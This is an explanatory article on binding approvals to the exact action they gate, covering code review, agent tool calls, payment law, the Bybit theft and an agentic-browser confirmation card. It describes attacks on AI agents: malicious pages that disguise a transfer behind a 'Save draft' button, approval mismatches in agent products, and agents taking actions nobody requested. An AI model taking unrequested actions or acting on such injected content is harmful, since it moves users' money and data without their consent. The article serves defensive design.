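# Binding safety checks to the outputs and actions they are meant to gate

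## What it means for a check to cover an output or action

A safety check is any test, classifier, evaluation or human review that yields a verdict on whether something may proceed. Developers of AI systems check the text a model produces, the actions it takes through other software, and whole models before release. A positive verdict is an approval, and a gate is the component that releases an output or runs an action only if it finds a valid approval. These checks protect people only if what passes through the gate is what the checker examined. Binding ensures this by making the gate accept an approval only for the specific output or action that was checked. Programmers faced this problem long before language models existed, and code review is a simple example.

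### A reviewed change that changes again

GitHub is a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. To change a project, a programmer saves one or more commits (snapshots of the files) on a separate branch, then opens a pull request, a request to merge that branch into the main one. A colleague reads the diff (the lines added and removed) and approves it. If the author then adds another commit to the branch, the pull request keeps its number, title and page, but its diff now contains lines that no reviewer has read.

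Whether a GitHub pull request still counts as approved after its diff changes depends on a setting. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, which documents the rules a project can impose on an important branch, dismissing stale approvals is optional. With the option on, GitHub stores the state of the diff at the moment of approval and treats that state as what the reviewer approved. If the diff later changes, through a new commit or because a related pull request has landed in the target branch, the approval lapses and nobody can merge until someone approves again. With the option off, the approval remains valid, and a developer can push code that differs from what the reviewer allowed, as OpenSSF, an open-source security body, explains in its recommendation *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*.

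Projects leave the option off because a large pull request with many reviewers would have to start again after every small correction. As a compromise, GitHub lets projects keep older approvals but require someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. Most of the listed approvers may then have read only an earlier version. GitHub advises that dismissing older approvals is safer for anyone worried about "hijacked" pull requests, where someone adds unapproved content to an approved request.

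The word "approved" conflates four things: the object checked, the verdict on it, the record of that verdict, and the object finally used. In the example, these are the diff at the time the reviewer approved it, the reviewer's judgement that it can be merged, the entry in GitHub's database, and the commit that ends up on the main branch. They usually match, so people forget that they are separate.

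The recorded status of a check can differ from its actual result. Many projects require automated tests to pass before a merge, and GitHub records the results as "status checks". A required status check allows the merge if its state is successful, skipped or neutral, so a merge can go ahead even if no test ran. Any person or program with write permission can also set that state, unless the project has named one application as the expected source.

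The object used can also differ from the object checked. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced a fix for one such gap. Previously, a user could build the merge commit locally and push it, and GitHub accepted it as long as it listed the right parent commits, even if it contained unreviewed changes. On branches with the relevant protections, GitHub now rejects such a commit unless its contents exactly match the merge that GitHub itself generates.

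The same announcement also changed how approvals count across pull requests. Approvals on several independent pull requests used to add up if the branches pointed to the same commit and had the same target, so a change could be merged although no single pull request had the approvals it needed. GitHub now counts an approval only towards the pull request on which the reviewer gave it, though one could argue that nothing had gone unchecked, since the reviewers had all been looking at the same commit. According to the current documentation, however, a pending or rejected review on one open pull request blocks any other whose branch points to the same commit. That asymmetry seems right for a gate, because applying an approval too broadly lets something unexamined through, whereas doing the same with a refusal means only that someone has to look again.

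### Status approval and bound approval

An approval attached to a person, session, tool or model in general, with no particular output or action in view, is a status approval. A bound approval names one object. The two lead to different gates:

```
status gate:
    if session.approved:
        run(action)
    else:
        refuse()

bound gate:
    fixed = copy(action)        # nothing may alter this copy
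    approval = find_approval(fixed)
    if approval.valid and approval.object == fixed:
        run(fixed)
    else:
        refuse()
```

The status gate's condition doesn't check the action, which appears only on the line that runs it, so every action in an approved session gets the same answer. The bound gate runs the same value that its condition compares. A real gate would usually compare digests, which are short values computed from the data, instead of the full objects. It would also have to make the comparison and the run behave as one uninterrupted step.

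Ordinary file permissions are status approvals. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog, gives the example of a user who tells Microsoft Word to save changes to a file. The write succeeds because the user owns the file. The operating system has no way to verify that this write is the one the user asked for, so it would also have allowed Word to write something else to the same file.

Status approvals are still useful, because nobody could confirm every file write by hand and a login has to count for more than one click. A developer's approval of a whole model is also a status approval with respect to any single answer the model later gives. People go wrong when they treat a status approval as if it covered the specific object they are looking at, such as when they rely on the "approved" label on a pull request that has changed since the review.

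### Three older ideas from computer security

The time-of-check to time-of-use gap, or TOCTOU, is the interval between a check and the use that relies on it, during which something can change. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied one form of it in the Unix operating system, where the object a name refers to changes between one reference and the next. A program looks up a file by name, finds that the user may write to it, then looks up the same name again to open it. If the name has come to refer to another file in the meantime, the program writes to a file that the check did not cover. Bishop and Dilger define the flaw as a program checking for some characteristic of an object and then acting on the assumption that it still holds, when it does not. They trace the idea to two research projects of the 1970s, and their method for detecting possible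 cases found a previously unreported flaw. A pull request is also a name in this sense, because a new commit changes what it refers to.

Complete mediation is the rule that every access must be checked. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, proposed a "reference monitor" that validates every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for complete analysis and testing. In Anderson's account, any programs exempt from the check are part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. GitHub's branch rules do not apply to administrators by default, so by this reasoning every administrator is part of the security apparatus. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder,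 1975) stated the principle as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It also urged scepticism about schemes that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Complete mediation does not guarantee binding. Anderson's list holds types of access, such as read or write, so a system can check every write without comparing any of them with what someone approved. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009), a textbook, comes closer by requiring a check of authenticity and integrity as well as authorization for every requested action.

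A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from two sources and uses the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what it calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy argues that the compiler received the file's name through one mechanism and the right to write to it through another, with nothing connecting the two. He proposes using a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies the file and authorizes the write. The user would then have needed to supply a token for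 the billing file, which he did not have. A bound approval applies the same idea more narrowly, since a capability fixes which file a program may write but not what it writes there.

### Checks in an AI agent's loop

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program, the harness, runs in a loop with access to tools. The harness gives the model a task, and the model replies with text that may contain a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a command to run or a message and the address to send it to. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, notes that many deployments let agents read files,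 run commands and call outside services with little or no human confirmation of each action.

Developers can put a check at several points in this loop. The check is often a guardrail, which is a program or classifier that examines a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls while the model is in use. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing test and clean up its temporary files.

A check on the input covers the user's request and runs before the agent has opened any files. It does not cover what the agent reads afterwards, including the results of its own tool calls, unless the harness also checks each new piece of text. A check on the plan covers a description of what the agent intends to do. A reviewer may approve "delete the temporary files", and ten steps later the model may write a command that names a different directory. The gate then has no exact command to compare it with, because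 the reviewer approved only the description.

A check on the tool call examines the tool and its arguments just before the call runs, which makes it the most natural place for a bound approval. But if the command runs a script, a check that reads only the command covers the script's name but not its contents. A check on the output covers the answer that the user will see. It can hold back a password that the model has copied into its summary, but by then the deletions have already happened.

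Rashidi's survey gives some evidence for placing the check at the tool call. One system in the survey, the Open Agent Passport, enforces its policy before each call executes. Its developers report that attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, and they state that this result assumes nobody has compromised the enforcement software.

Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a check in the wrong place. When a user started it in an untrusted project folder, it could execute the project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Anthropic has since patched the flaw. Rashidi treats it as a time-of-check race, which fairly describes its general form, although nothing had to change after the check because the code could run before it. Even when the dialog appears on time, accepting it is only a status approval,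 because the user agrees to trust a folder without seeing any of the commands that will follow.

The survey also reports a measurement in which agents took harmless actions that nobody had requested, at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. Rashidi found no access-control paper in the collection that addresses this. This is probably because, as in the Word example, the agent has permission to take these actions, so a permission check passes them. Only a comparison with the user's request would show that they were not requested.

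### A bound check can still be wrong

Binding determines which output or action a verdict applies to, but it does not make the verdict any better. If a reviewer misses a bug in a diff and approves it, and GitHub merges exactly that diff, the binding has worked even though the bug is now in the main branch.

A denylist, which is a list of commands that an agent may not run, can be checked against the right object and still fail. A harness can compare the list with the exact command it is about to execute. Rashidi describes a study that collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub and ran commands in an isolated environment to test whether the lists blocked what they were meant to block. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of gap considered. Tighter binding would not have helped, because the rules themselves failed to match commands they were meant to block. Rashidi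 adds that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy itself.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole". An exact comparison between the approved object and the one used comes close to being such a mechanism, but it will also pass an object that a careless reviewer approved, or one that somebody approved under a colleague's name. Anderson explicitly excluded the second problem from the reference monitor, whose design assumes that the system has already identified every user correctly at all times.

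## Identifying exactly what was approved

A bound gate runs an action only if it equals the action that somebody approved. The gate receives the action as structured text, and programs can write the same action in many ways. For example, two programs may put the amount and payee of a payment in a different order, or write the same amount as 500 and 500.00. A gate that compares the raw text may therefore refuse an approved payment, while a gate that compares only part of the text may run a payment that nobody approved. The gate's builder has to decide which requests count as equal before anyone approves one.

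### From a request to a digest

The usual solution is to put the request in canonical form, one agreed way of writing it, and compute a digest of the result. Agents commonly write tool calls in JSON, a text format made of named fields such as `"amount": 500`. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form for JSON. Its rules remove the spaces between elements, sort named fields alphabetically, including nested ones, and give each number a single spelling, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. Items in a list keep their order. Any two programs that follow these rules turn equal data into identical bytes. RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard.

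A hash function such as SHA-256 then reduces those bytes to a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters, however long the request is. Anyone who knows the request can compute the digest, so it isn't an approval until something links it to the approver. The approver's device can sign it, or the gate can store it next to the approver's name in a database that the agent cannot write to.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a signature-based gateway they built, called ASU, which runs on a different computer from the agent. ASU converts each tool call to the canonical form defined in RFC 8785 and computes a SHA-256 digest. The approver's phone then uses a passkey, a cryptographic key for logging in to websites without a password, to sign a challenge that contains a commitment to that digest. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature later.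 The canonical form excludes the agent's explanation of the call, so rewording the explanation cannot change what the approval covers. They also audited ten existing agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent's loop) and, by their reading of the interfaces, found none that produces an approval record a third party could verify.

Other designs keep the record on the server. *Approval Laundering* (2026) proposes a token that combines a digest of the arguments with six other fields, including the tool, the session and an expiry time. A gate that has kept the whole request can also do without a digest. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' permissions, describes two implementations of single-use approval. The Python implementation compares digests, which works only if no two requests share one. The other, written in the proof language Lean, avoids that assumption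 by comparing the requests themselves. The assumption is safe in practice with SHA-256, so the choice is mostly about convenience. A digest is short and easy to sign, and the gate doesn't have to copy a long request into every approval record.

### One payment from request to execution

Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay a joiner's invoice. The agent produces this tool call:

```
{ "tool": "send_payment",
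  "payee": "Marsh Joinery",
  "account": "40718823",
  "amount": "500.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "reference": "Invoice 212" }
```

The quotation marks around the amount make it a string of characters and not a number. Programmers often store money this way, and Rundgren and colleagues themselves recommend strings for numbers that need more precision than ordinary JSON numbers offer. But their rules leave the content of strings alone. "500" and "500.00" remain different strings with different digests, although the bank would transfer the same sum for either. The gate needs an extra rule for amounts, such as converting them all to whole cents. With that rule, the canonical form is a single line (wrapped here to fit):

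```
{"account":"40718823","amount_cents":50000,"currency":"EUR",
"payee":"Marsh Joinery","reference":"Invoice 212","tool":"send_payment"}
```

The gate stores this line and computes its digest, D. Ana's phone shows her the payment, and when she approves it the phone signs a short record:

```
approver:         Ana
digest:           D
one-time number:  8841
expires:          14:10
```

The one-time number and the expiry are there because the digest depends only on the request. If the agent sent the same request again next week, the digest would be the same, and without these two fields the agent could use Ana's approval to pay the invoice twice.

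When the agent requests the payment, the gate puts the new request in canonical form and recomputes the digest. It checks that the result equals D, that the signature is Ana's, and that the record is unexpired and unused. If every check passes, the gate marks the record as used and makes the payment described in the stored line.

Four variations on the request show how much depends on what the gate compares:

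| Request that reaches the gate | Gate compares raw text | Gate compares canonical form | Canonical form omits the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fields in a different order | refuses | pays | pays |
| Amount "500", not "500.00" | refuses | pays | pays |
| Amount "5000.00" | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Account 40718832, all else equal | refuses | refuses | **pays** |

The right-hand column describes a gate whose builder thought that the payee's name was enough to identify the recipient, so the canonical form leaves out the account, which determines where the money goes. A payment to a different account under the name Marsh Joinery therefore produces the same digest that Ana signed. Her signature is genuine, the digests match and the record is fresh, so the gate pays someone she never agreed to pay, even though no part of the cryptography has failed.

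A gate can guard against such omissions by running only the stored canonical form, as ASU does. If the builder leaves the account number out of that form, the bank receives a payment order with no account in it. The order will probably fail, and the builder will notice on the first test. If the gate instead checks the canonical form but forwards the agent's original request, payments go through normally and the omission stays hidden until one goes to the wrong account.

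### Names and the things they refer to

A digest covers the text of a request, which often refers to things by name. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examines approvals that agents rely on after circumstances have changed. The paper distinguishes what a request states, such as its target and arguments, from the premises of the approval, which are outside facts that the approval relied on, such as the content of a file. Comparing requests does not protect these premises.

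If a developer approves the command `sh ./script.sh` and someone then rewrites the script, the command's digest stays the same. Branch names and pull requests have the same weakness, because their contents can change after approval. A commit's identifier is much safer to approve, because Git computes it from the commit's contents and history, so changing the contents produces a different identifier.

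The same approach works for the script. The gate can add a digest of the file's content to the canonical form and, before running the command, recompute the digest from the exact copy it will run. This covers only the script file itself. If the script loads or downloads other files, which may load more in turn, someone has to decide which of them the approval should cover.

Some names don't refer to content that a gate could hash. An account number is a name that the bank connects to a customer, and a mail provider does the same for an email address. Including the account number in Ana's approval is still a large improvement, because the approval then depends on the bank's records rather than on a payee name that anyone can type.

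Agent frameworks also differ in how they match an approval to a pending call. According to Santos-Grueiro, version 1.4.4 of LangChain's component for human approval matches approvals to calls by their position in a list. Version 0.23.1 of OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the decision by the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not specify what a one-time approval is tied to. Any call can occupy a given position in a list, so matching by position is sound only if nothing can reorder or replace the calls while the approver is deciding.

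### Seventeen flaws that developers have fixed

Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories, the notices in which developers announce a flaw and its fix. They concern OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent; Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; and Claude Code. Santos-Grueiro set the inclusion rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a patched version, an approval (or a list or policy of permitted actions), and a lasting effect outside what that approval covered. The survey excludes mistakes in parsing commands, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and actions that ran without approval. It also excludes four advisories that a reader could reasonably interpret either way.

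In twelve of the seventeen cases, the approval never covered what the product executed, and nothing had to change in between. In the other five, something changed after the approval and the product continued to accept it. Two cases of each kind:

| Product | Approved | Executed | Change after approval? | What the fix checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | `sh ./script.sh` | the script's rewritten content | yes | the script matches a snapshot from the time of approval |
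| Cursor | the settings entry for an MCP server | the entry's command, which someone had edited later | yes | the user approves again when the entry changes |
| Claude Code | a plugin at one fixed commit | the latest commit on a branch of the same name | no | the commit equals the approved one |
| OpenClaw | a run on one node | the run on another node | no | the two nodes are the same |

An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, and its settings entry includes the command that starts it. A node in OpenClaw is a device where the agent can run commands.

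The split shows that some mismatches between approval and action are not races. In the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, CWE-367 is the number for time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. The vendors gave that number to four of the five cases in which something changed and to none of the other twelve. Checking closer to execution would not have fixed the node case if the gate still never compared the nodes. That omission is the same mistake as leaving the account number out of Ana's payment.

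Santos-Grueiro writes that each fix checks one fact, and that most do so at the moment of execution. At least one fix checks slightly more, since it ties an OpenClaw approval to the command's arguments, working directory and environment together. Overall, though, developers added one missing field at a time. Seven of the seventeen fixes widen what the product records in an approval or shows to the approver. OpenClaw accounts for thirteen of the advisories, and its fixes are spread over ten versions, from 2026.2.14 to 2026.8.1. A canonical form that covered the full input of each command from the start would have prevented several of these flaws, though not those that involved a premise, such as the rewritten script.

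The survey can't show how common these flaws are because it includes only those that someone found, fixed and published. OpenClaw's large share may partly reflect how openly its developers publish. The sorting into categories also relied on Santos-Grueiro's own judgment. As a check, an AI agent independently applied the inclusion rules to all 21 candidate advisories and reached the same decision on 18.

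### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European Union law already requires banks to bind a customer's approval to a specific payment. For electronic payments that a customer makes remotely, Article 97(2) of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires the payment provider to link the customer's authentication to a specific amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 contains the technical details. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise those standards, the authentication code must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both while authenticating, and any change to either must invalidate the code.

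If Ana's bank gives her a code for paying 500 euros to Marsh Joinery, the code won't work for 600 euros or for another payee. A correct password alone would be only a status approval.

The dynamic-linking rule names only two fields, so it does not require the code to lapse if the reference on the payment changes. For a bank transfer, the two fields cover most of what could go wrong. Other actions have more details that matter, such as an email's recipients, text and attachments, or a command's working directory. Kodathala and colleagues take dynamic linking as their model for agents but extend it to the complete effect of the action.

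Even for payments, "payee" is imprecise, because the customer recognises a name while the payment is routed by an account identifier. EU law addresses this with a separate check of whether the name and identifier match. Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer that check on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

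The successor to these rules, the Payment Services Regulation, keeps dynamic linking. In the agreed text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026, Article 85(8) requires strong authentication for remote payment orders to include elements that link the transaction to a specific amount and payee. Article 85(9) lets providers instead use other harmonised security measures for some contactless payments on customers' own devices, provided these measures have an identical effect and protect the amount and payee through every phase of initiating the payment.

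The regulation was not yet law in November 2026. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) confirms that the Council adopted its position on 29 October. The European Parliament's economic affairs committee approved its recommendations by 45 votes to two, and The Paypers gives 14 December 2026 as the indicative date for the full Parliament's vote. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, PSD2's version of dynamic linking still applies.

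If a fraudster persuades a customer to approve the wrong payment, dynamic linking doesn't help, because the amount and payee are exactly the ones she saw. Under the new regulation, the customer's payment provider must refund the full amount if the fraudster impersonated that provider and the customer promptly reports the fraud to the provider and the police. The refund right doesn't extend to victims of investment or romance scams.

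### How strict the comparison should be

An exact comparison will sometimes reject a request that the approver would have accepted. For example, computers can store the letter é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent, and RFC 8785 deliberately preserves the difference. Two requests to pay "Café Noor" can therefore look identical on Ana's screen but have different digests. Reordering a list of email recipients also changes the digest, although the same people would receive the same message.

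Premises can also be too strict. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, five language models updated support tickets under a policy that tied each approval to the version number of the whole ticket. When someone changed a field that the model had not read, the version number changed and the approval lapsed. This caused four refusals for one model and three for each of the other four. In another case, all five models sent two updates together, both approved at version 7. The first update changed the version number, so the gate refused the second every time. That refusal was needless if the approver had approved both updates as a pair, but an approver who had assumed the ticket would stay as it was might have wanted to look again. In related tests, narrower premises that covered only facts relevant to the action allowed nine harmless cases that a counter for the entire service refused.

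Each needless refusal means another request for approval, and a person who has to approve the same payment three times is unlikely to read it carefully the third time.

Loosening the canonical form carries the opposite risk, since any rule that merges two spellings might also merge two different actions. Converting file names to lower case is harmless on a system that ignores case, but on most Linux systems Report.txt and report.txt can be separate files, and an approval to delete one would also match the other. Numbers can cause the same problem unintentionally. RFC 8785 treats JSON numbers as standard double-precision values, which cannot represent every integer above about nine quadrillion. If a programmer stores sixteen-digit account numbers as JSON numbers, 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 become the same value, and an approval for one account matches the other. Storing them as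 strings avoids this, as Rundgren and colleagues recommend for long integers.

A sensible test for any such rule is whether the system that carries out the action treats the two versions as identical. The bank transfers the same sum for "500" and "500.00", so the gate can treat them as the same. It should not do this for "Marsh Joinery" and "Marsh Joinery Ltd", which may be different companies, even though most mix-ups of the two names on invoices are innocent.

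If the approver doesn't mind some variation, the approval can state what is allowed. Ana might approve any amount up to 520 euros for this invoice, in case the joiner adds a delivery charge. The limit is then part of what she reads and signs, so she can refuse it, unlike a rounding rule in the gate's code that she has never seen.

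## Showing the approver the action that will run

When Ana approves the joiner's invoice, her phone signs a digest of the payment, but she reads only a line that some program has written on the screen. If the screen shows 500 euros to Marsh Joinery while the phone signs a payment of 5,000 euros to someone else, every later comparison succeeds and the gate makes a payment she never agreed to. The binding then makes the record appear to prove that she did agree. The screen therefore has to show the payment that her phone is signing.

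### What you see is what you sign

In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) for digital signatures on documents. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* describes it as the ability to demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and that nobody can sign a tampered document.

A correct digest does not ensure that the approver saw the action that will run. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues describe the phrase "what you see is what you sign" as "intrinsically wrong", because a signer sees only one possible representation of a document's bits. Two programs can display the same file differently, for instance if one hides comments. The signer has judged only what her program displayed, even though the digest covers the whole file.

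The display may also be deliberately false. Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature's security depends on the integrity of the computer that produces it as well as on the cryptography, and that signers do not always control that computer.

A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, signs transactions itself and shows them on its own screen. If the owner's laptop shows the wrong transaction, the device can still show the real one. This helps only if the device can describe the transaction in readable words and the owner reads them.

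### The Bybit theft

Around 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The money was in a cold (offline) wallet, which Bybit managed through a service called Safe{Wallet}. At least three people had to sign each transaction.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), from the security firm NCC Group, reports that Bybit's signers believed they were approving a routine internal transfer. The attackers had used a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer to alter Safe{Wallet}'s web page. The page worked normally for everyone else, but when Bybit was about to move money out of the targeted wallet, the page displayed the intended transfer and sent a different transaction for signing.

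The signatures authorized a change of control. A wallet of this type is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, and the signed message replaced the program that governed the wallet with one the attackers had written. The contract confirmed that the signatures were valid for exactly that message and then executed it, so the gate's binding worked. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes the wallet but does not operate it, reported that external researchers had found no vulnerabilities in the contracts or the source code of the web page. Requiring several signers added less protection than it seemed to, because they all relied on the same altered page.

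Rivas and colleagues conclude that Safe's server passed the original transfer to the later signers with a signature that did not match it. They confirmed that the server now rejects a proposal unless its digest and signature match. That check could have exposed the mismatch after the first signature, although attackers who controlled the web page could still have changed what the page displayed.

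Investigators know less about what the signers' hardware wallets showed. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said in a livestream that the web page had looked correct and that he had not verified the data on his device. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which traced the stolen funds, gives a similar account of the signers in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM.

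It is unclear how much the signers would have noticed if they had looked. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what typical wallets would have displayed. Some show the fields of such a message separately, while others ask the owner to sign without showing them. Even wallets that showed the fields would have left the core of the transaction as raw data, and the most important visible difference was a numeric code for the type of operation. Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with the same code that January, so a signer who noticed the code could reasonably have taken it for normal.

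### Clear signing

In the blockchain industry, "blind signing" means approving a transaction without being able to read what it does. On 12 May 2026, a working group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, launched a standard meant to end it. In the foundation's announcement, *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) names Bybit as an example of the problem and "What You See Is What You Sign" as the goal.

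A raw transaction is mostly addresses, codes and long numbers. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a file format for the extra information a wallet needs to display these properly. With a suitable description, a wallet could show 500000000 as "500 USDC". Anyone can contribute descriptions to a public registry, though Bruikman particularly encourages developers to describe their own applications. According to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*, a companion standard, ERC-8176, lets independent reviewers attest that a description is accurate. Each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Ledger, the hardware-wallet maker that introduced the idea in 2023, says that clear signing never modifies the transaction and only adds a display layer, which the device verifies.

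The signer now has to trust whoever wrote and reviewed the description, since an inaccurate one produces a screen that is easy to read and wrong. Contributors to *EIP-7730*, the standard's discussion thread, have disagreed about what should happen when that trust breaks down. One argued that a wallet that finds no valid attestation should simply refuse to clear-sign. Another wanted a separate state for contracts that the registry has removed as malicious. The second proposal seems better, because without that state a user cannot tell a malicious contract from a new one that nobody has described yet.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

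Coverage is also voluntary, and the standard does not guarantee that a transaction is safe, as the research firm Four Pillars points out. At Bybit, the attackers' contract would presumably have had no trusted description, so a device that supported clear signing would have shown a warning or raw data where the signers expected a plain transfer. That would have alerted them much more clearly than a numeric code, but only if they looked at the device.

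*ERC-8213*, which also cites Bybit, proposes that wallets always offer to show a digest of what the user is signing. The signer could compare it with a digest from a second computer. This check doesn't rely on anyone's description of what is being signed, but the signer again has to check a string of characters.

### The Verifiable Action Card

With AI agents, the model itself may write the description that the approver sees. In an agentic browser, a model reads web pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons under the user's logins. These browsers commonly ask for confirmation before an action that is hard to undo. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) argue that these prompts take their wording from labels on the web page or from the model's text. Someone who controls part of the page can influence both.

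A pending action *a* has true parameters θ(*a*), such as its recipient and amount, and the user sees a description σ. An ordinary approval prompt computes σ = f(ℓ, m), where ℓ is the page's label and m is the model's text. This formula omits θ(*a*), so the description can look harmless whatever the action does. The card computes σ = g(θ(*a*), I), where I is the instruction the user typed. A malicious page can still put a stranger's account into the form, but the card will then show that account.

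The design has five components:

1. Provenance fencing marks the text that the model reads as coming either from the user or from the page.
2. The action descriptor is a record of the real action. Just before the agent acts, the browser's code reads the button and the form around it and records the verb, destination, recipient, amount and any file to upload.
3. The card displays this record in the browser's own interface, where the web page cannot restyle it or push a line out of view. "Deny" is the most prominent button.
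4. The risk gate uses the form's structure, not the button's label, to decide whether an action needs confirmation. It marks the risk as elevated if an outside recipient or an amount is missing from the user's instruction, or if the user asked only for information.
5. Execution binding compares the outgoing request with the approved values at the moment of dispatch. If they differ, the browser aborts the action and shows the card again.

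The model writes none of the card, and the design assumes that an attacker may have compromised the model. But the design trusts the browser and the user's computer, so the card would not protect against an attack like the one on Bybit, where the attackers altered the software that drew the display.

The dispatch check also covers only part of the action. In one passage, Irshad and colleagues list the recipient and the amount, the same two fields as in European payment law. In another, they add the verb and the destination. Neither list includes the text of a message, and the descriptor doesn't either, so a user who approves an email through the card approves the address but not the text. The comparison ignores capitalisation and spaces in the recipient and normalises amounts by their digits. The description doesn't explain how the rule handles decimal points. If it kept only the digits,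 it would treat 50.00 and 5000 as equal.

### One transfer through the card

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a single button, labelled "Save draft", but the form behind it orders a transfer of 5000 to a stranger. The two kinds of confirmation present the same click like this:

| | Prompt built from the label | Card built from the form |
|---|---|---|
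| Action | Save draft | transfer |
| Recipient | not shown | the stranger's address |
| Amount | not shown | 5000 |
| Source of these details | not shown | the page |
| Risk | not shown | elevated |

The agent chooses the "Save draft" button because its label matches the task. Before the click, the browser's code reads the form and finds a recipient and an amount. The risk gate classifies the click as a form submission that needs confirmation, and it finds neither value in the user's instruction. The destination field gives no warning because the destination is the bank's own website. The confirmation card appears, the user denies the action, and the log records that nothing ran. With the ordinary prompt, the user reads "Save draft", which is what she asked for, and her approval sends the money.

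The dispatch check matters in a different case, where the user wants to pay someone she has named. The card correctly shows that payee and she approves, but the page replaces the recipient as the form is submitted. The browser compares the outgoing recipient with the approved one and aborts. Without that comparison, the wrong person would be paid even though the card was accurate, because the recipient changes between approval and submission, in the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

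### Results with a scripted confirmer

Irshad and colleagues built 24 scenarios, thirteen attacks and eleven legitimate tasks, and ran them with four confirmation arrangements. They judged each outcome by what the test server received, so an agent could not pass by claiming success. These are the pooled results:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked | Prompts per legitimate task |
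|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Prompt built from the label | 72% | 77% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% | 0% | 0.95 |

The 78% completion rate mostly reflects the agents' own limits, since they finished only 80% of the legitimate tasks even when no confirmation was required. Removing provenance fencing let no attacks through, so the protection came from the other components.

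The paper gives several versions of its baseline, the rate at which attacks succeeded without a gate. The abstract puts it at 68% to 100%, the list of contributions at 80% to 100%, and the pooled figure is 78%. The results for each model explain most of the difference:

| Model | Trials | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, with card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 133 | 68% | 0% |
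| gpt-oss-120b | 115 | 83% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20 | 80% | 0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18 | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (separate run) | 20 | 80% | 0% |

The correct range is 68% to 100%. The narrower range is correct only without Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the top of both ranges comes from a model with seven trials. The pooled 78% covers the first five models, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120b supply about 85% of those trials.

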